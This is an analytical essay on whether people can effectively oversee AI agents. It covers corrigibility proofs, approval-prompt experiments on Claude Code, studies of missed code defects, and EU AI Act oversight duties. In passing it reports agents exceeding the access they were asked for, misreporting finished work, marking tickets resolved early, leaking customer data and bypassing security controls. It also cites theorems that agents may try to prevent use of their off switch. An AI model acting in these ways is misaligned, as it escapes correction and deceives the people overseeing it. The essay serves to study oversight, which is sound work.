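Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five goals in order of priority: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. Suppose the task payoff always lies between −3 and 3, so that acting can beat waiting by at most 6. The assistant scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting, a difference of 2. If we ignore the three goals in between, any weight above 3 on waiting makes waiting the better choice. The assistant then waits even if it is certain that the action is good and the human decides by tossing a coin. Nayebi proves that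 this holds however information is divided between the human and the assistant, and however often the human errs.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a machine should give shutdown commands absolute priority, so that no amount of success at other tasks could outweigh one. In pursuing its lower-priority goals, the machine remains uncertain about what the human wants. A strict requirement to stop when told to can therefore be combined with uncertainty, which gives the machine a reason to ask.

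Requiring a machine to wait for its principal's decision protects a principal who can't tell whether the machine's confidence is justified. Suppose the shop owner errs 20% of the time and her agent is 99% sure of a merge, again with payoffs of +2 and −3. By its own calculation, the agent should not wait for her. If its confidence is justified, requiring it to wait lowers the average payoff from 1.95 to 1.58. If such merges are really good only 70% of the time, the requirement raises the average payoff from 0.50 to 0.94. She should want the requirement unless she thinks the agent's confidence is at least 54% likely to be justified. If the payoff of a bad merge is −10 instead of −3, that figure rises to 87%. These gains depend on her catching most of the bad merges. With payoffs of +2 and −3, requiring the agent to obey random refusals would make her worse off whether such merges are good 99%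 or 70% of the time.

The requirement can also specify whose refusal counts. For example, a car could be required to obey its adult owner but not a toddler, so it wouldn't have to estimate anyone's judgement during the journey.

Such a requirement has drawbacks besides blocking good actions that the human wrongly refuses. In Nayebi's design, any action the assistant takes without approval counts as a failure. Under that rule, the research leader would have to approve every message and meeting her AI secretary handles. A narrower rule, under which the secretary must only stop when she refuses, would save her time but protect her only in matters she hears about. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance considerably, and that their advocates need better evidence than they have given to justify this loss in performance.

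The requirement is also difficult to build into a system that pursues goals competently. Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the use of their off switch. Thorstad explains that one of these conditions is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it interfered with the switch. Nayebi's design does not meet this condition, because it scores waiting and access to the switch directly. Thorstad compares the problem to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has asked, and a machine's preference could depend on this too.

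Nayebi's proofs also allow for imperfect training, but the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors in what the system has learned. His guarantee of benefit over many rounds rests on an especially demanding assumption, that every safe round is expected to do as well as the best possible round. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one an attacker has altered, will ever break the requirement, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

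Nayebi proves that even a perfectly obedient assistant can do harm on average, and that a beneficial one can be disobedient. To rule out harm on average in a single round, he adds two assumptions. The human must refuse whenever the action looks worse than shutting down, given what she has seen and been told, and shutting down must do no harm on average. These resemble the second and third premises of the argument for control but are weaker, because she need only make sensible use of whatever information she has. A human who approves every proposal because they are good on average therefore satisfies the first assumption. Some proposals will still harm her, and the assistant's willingness to obey a refusal won't prevent this, because she has no reason to refuse.

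## What people catch when they approve an AI agent's actions

Even an agent that obeys every refusal protects the shop owner only if she refuses the right commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment on how often people do. It announced that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, would by default stop asking many users to approve each action, and that an automated check would review the actions instead.

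### One planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

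Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Part of the decline may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. The decline is also consistent with approving becoming a habit.

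Some caution is warranted because Anthropic was defending a product change. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people might read more carefully when they could lose a year of their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can be harder to spot. At Anthropic, one employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full control over the whole account.

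Some evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the model graded only flagged sessions.

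### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. They may well, but the rate alone is weak evidence of this because most commands are safe to approve.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9%, which is more than real users approve. A user who refused 3% of prompts at random would approve 97% of commands, including 97% of the dangerous ones. A high approval rate is therefore consistent with both careful and careless review, and Parliament's record on statutory instruments was ambiguous in the same way.

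The planted command is better evidence because the experimenters knew the right answer, as did the researchers who sent a patient with healthy teeth to 180 dentists. Late in a session, testers refused a clearly dangerous command 5% of the time, while real users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at about the same rate as real users, they were by then barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

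Suppose that a user gets 200 prompts a day and that one in 1,000 is dangerous, or one every five days. The table shows how long she would take on average to stop her first dangerous command at these rates.

| Share of dangerous commands caught | Average time to the first catch | Dangerous commands approved before it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 100 days | 19 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 37 days | 6.4 |
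| 17% (testers early in a session) | 29 days | 4.9 |
| 89% (automated check) | 6 days | 0.1 |

If she answers all 200 prompts in one sitting, three-quarters of them come after the fiftieth. Her average catch rate is then about 8%, and she takes about two months to make her first catch. At a 3% refusal rate, she also refuses six commands a day, nearly all of them safe.

Many users see only some of these decisions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. The first premise of the argument for control is that the important decisions reach the principal. That premise fails in the sessions that began without prompts, because the principal chose to switch them off.

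### Adding a person to the automated check

Anthropic's figures also show whether the check and the testers missed the same commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands (89.0%), and adding the testers' refusals raised the total to 943 (89.6%). If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They refused six. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the commands that the check allowed were probably harder for people to catch too.

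But shared errors explain only a small part of why people added so little. The larger reason is that the testers refused so few dangerous commands of any kind. Even if their errors had been independent of the check's, the two together would have caught only 90.5% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who caught half of what the check missed would have raised the total to 94.5%.

The check also makes serious mistakes. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed nine of them (17%). According to the article, switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In August, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment, because the average tester was not a careful reviewer, but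 it is of limited use to the shop owner, who cannot judge a command by reading it.

### How well people know what they have missed

A supervisor who could tell when her judgement was unreliable would at least know when to get help. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared people's confidence with their results. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed a test in two others, and code that passed the test but contained a silent defect in the last two. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

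Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were nearly as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one.

Participants had usually done some checking, so measuring only how much they checked would have missed most of the problem. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory test, for example by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. But they looked for something that could go wrong in that particular task in only 40 cases. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and recognised it in 30.

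Participants judged their effort more accurately than their success. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on defects they fixed as on those they didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8). A supervisor might therefore learn more by asking herself whether she has checked as carefully as usual than by asking whether the work seems right.

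Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though practice may explain part of the gain. Their average confidence hardly changed. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

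Overconfidence is only part of the explanation, because many people approve work they know they have not understood. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

The survey also asked how carefully developers reviewed both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes while writing it. An action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

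Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after accounting for how much each developer used agents. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving actions less carefully than others did for six of the seven types of action.

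The survey relies on self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, and Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be sensible. The results give a reason to doubt that warnings alone would make people careful, but they cannot show that knowing about risks makes people careless.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect, and sorted these failures into 23 categories. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of the failures. The more severe users thought a category was, the harder they expected it to be to notice (the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). For example, they considered bypassing a security control both very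 serious and hard to notice.

The ratings measure expectations rather than detection. Users who had experienced a type of failure thought it less serious and usually easier to notice than those who had not. But people can't report failures they didn't notice, so experience may teach them mainly about the failures that are easy to see. It may therefore make them more confident without making them better at finding other failures.

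### Supervisors who cannot program

None of these studies was designed to test people who cannot program. Anthropic ran a coding study, Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, and 45% of the users who rated failures for Mittal and colleagues were software engineers. The closest evidence on the shop owner's position comes from the beginners in the experiment on silent defects, who fixed 17% of the defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates mean little, but the direction is plausible. How often participants used AI agents made no measurable difference.

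One task suggests what a person without programming knowledge could do. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed this defect in 75% of cases, compared with 8% for the hardest defect. Reading the code would have revealed it, but so would entering a charge and an equal refund, since the balance should then be zero. The shop owner knows what a refund is and could run that test without reading any code. She would still have to think of testing a refund, and many participants ran only the example they had been given.

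Outside programming, the evidence in these studies is mostly anecdotal. More than half of the users in Mittal and colleagues' study also gave agents administrative work, and some Reddit posts came from businesses. One described a customer service agent that was judged by how quickly it resolved requests and marked them as resolved before customers had confirmed it. Another agent revealed other customers' names and reservation times. Such reports show what can happen, but not how often people catch it. The earlier experiments on persuasion tested lay judgement more directly, and their listeners could barely tell when an AI system's claims were inaccurate.

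In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also make the automated check the default in most of its Claude apps, whose users include many people who do not program. The safety figures it had published were for Claude Code.

### What might give a lay supervisor more capacity

The automated check was the only remedy these studies tested, though some of their results help indicate which remedies are promising. A remedy would have to supply some of what makes a veto usable, such as attention or knowledge from a source other than the agent.

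Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts to approve single actions. A plan is easier for a lay supervisor to judge because the agent can state its rule in words she understands. If the agent proposes to merge all customers who share a surname, an initial and an address, the shop owner may remember a father and daughter who live together and are both listed as J. Moreau. She would be unlikely to notice the problem from the commands that carry out the rule.

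The 39% figure is as ambiguous as the 97%. People may reject a plan because it is dangerous, because they have changed their minds, or because they dislike the design. Nobody planted a bad plan to test whether people would reject it. Even a well-judged approval protects the principal only if the agent follows the plan. Departures from the expected course of work, including from plans the user had approved, made up 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues identified on Reddit. These posts cannot show how common such departures are, because people post about what annoys them.

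Wu and colleagues suggest that low-risk actions should run automatically, risky ones should need approval, and some should be impossible for agents to take. People would then get fewer and more serious requests. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to ask less often, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

Suppose that software passes on only ten of the owner's 200 daily prompts, and that these ten include 90% of the dangerous ones. She now meets one dangerous command in every 56 prompts instead of one in 1,000. If she still refuses only 17% of them, she stops

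$$0.9 \times 0.17 = 15\%$$

of all dangerous commands, barely more than the average tester. If she uses the time she has saved to consult someone and catches 60%, she stops 54%. The remaining 10% never reach her, however careful she is.

**Reversible actions.** In Wu and colleagues' survey, 19% of the answers about what would justify giving agents more freedom mentioned ways to limit or undo damage. Checkpoints and backups change what the principal needs to know, because she can wait and judge the result instead of the command.

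For example, suppose that a bad merge costs the shop owner $1,000 if it is permanent and $50 if she restores the old records in time. With a backup and no approval prompts, if she notices 60% of bad merges in time, each costs her on average

$$0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 1{,}000 = 430$$

dollars. With prompts but no backup, and the testers' average catch rate, each bad merge that the agent proposes costs her $864. The backup is better as long as she notices more than about 14% of bad merges, but she may not notice a missing invoice until the backup has expired. Nor can a backup recall a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger. It therefore makes sense to let the agent work freely on what the owner can restore and to reserve her veto for what she cannot, though these studies did not test that arrangement.

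Only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions. A log helps only if it records what happened, and an agent's own report may be inaccurate. One Reddit user's agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged. The software around the agent should therefore keep the log.

The shop owner also needs a record she can understand. Mittal and colleagues propose arranging it by the user's goals, with screenshots or short replays to show what the agent did. The owner could then look up "customers at the same address" and see which records the agent had merged. Baum and colleagues want the principal to revise her written rules after each inspection, but they acknowledge that the rules and inspections could become a ritual that gives only an illusion of control. Neither proposal has experimental support yet.

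**Expert reviewers.** The advanced programmers fixed silent defects more than three times as often as the beginners. A small shop could not pay a programmer to watch an agent all day, but it might pay one for an hour to review a plan, test it on a copy of the database and check that the backup works. The shop owner would be relying on an expert she cannot check, but that expert would gain nothing if the merge went ahead.

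### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The high-risk category covers many uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure. It might well include a system that controlled a town's water treatment, but probably not a tool that tidies a shop's customer list.

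According to Baum and colleagues, Article 14 requires a system to enable its overseers to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also help them remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

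These duties address much of the argument for control. Understanding and interpretation concern whether the overseer can tell good proposals from bad, and the stop button concerns whether the system obeys a refusal. The requirement of a safe state also limits how bad the default can be.

When an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the EU AI Act's *Article 14* also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

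Under Article 26, deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. The provider is responsible for building a system that such people can oversee.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

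Critics doubt that the duties will produce good oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. The 2026 studies also suggest that overseers who are aware of automation bias may still approve commands without reading them. Participants who had just seen their own mistakes remained as confident as before, and developers who knew of problems with agents reported approving actions less carefully.

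A legal requirement that overseers be competent may also fail to make them so. A town council that deployed a water treatment system could appoint its clerk as overseer, send him on a two-day course and show him the stop button, and he still would not know when to press it. He might also have to answer 40 alerts an hour, which would be too many for even a highly competent overseer.

Much will depend on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The testers in Anthropic's study might have done well on a checklist, since each of them saw the dangerous command before it was due to run and had a working button to refuse it. An experiment would have shown how few of them stopped it. If a regulator planted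 20 dangerous commands, an overseer who caught 80% would stop about 16, while one who performed like the average tester would stop about three.

If a deployer's overseers failed such a test, the deployer might not find anyone who could pass it. Baum and colleagues argue that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent until effective oversight is possible. They leave open whether the Act would require this, because the oversight Article 14 requires depends on each system's risks, autonomy and context of use.
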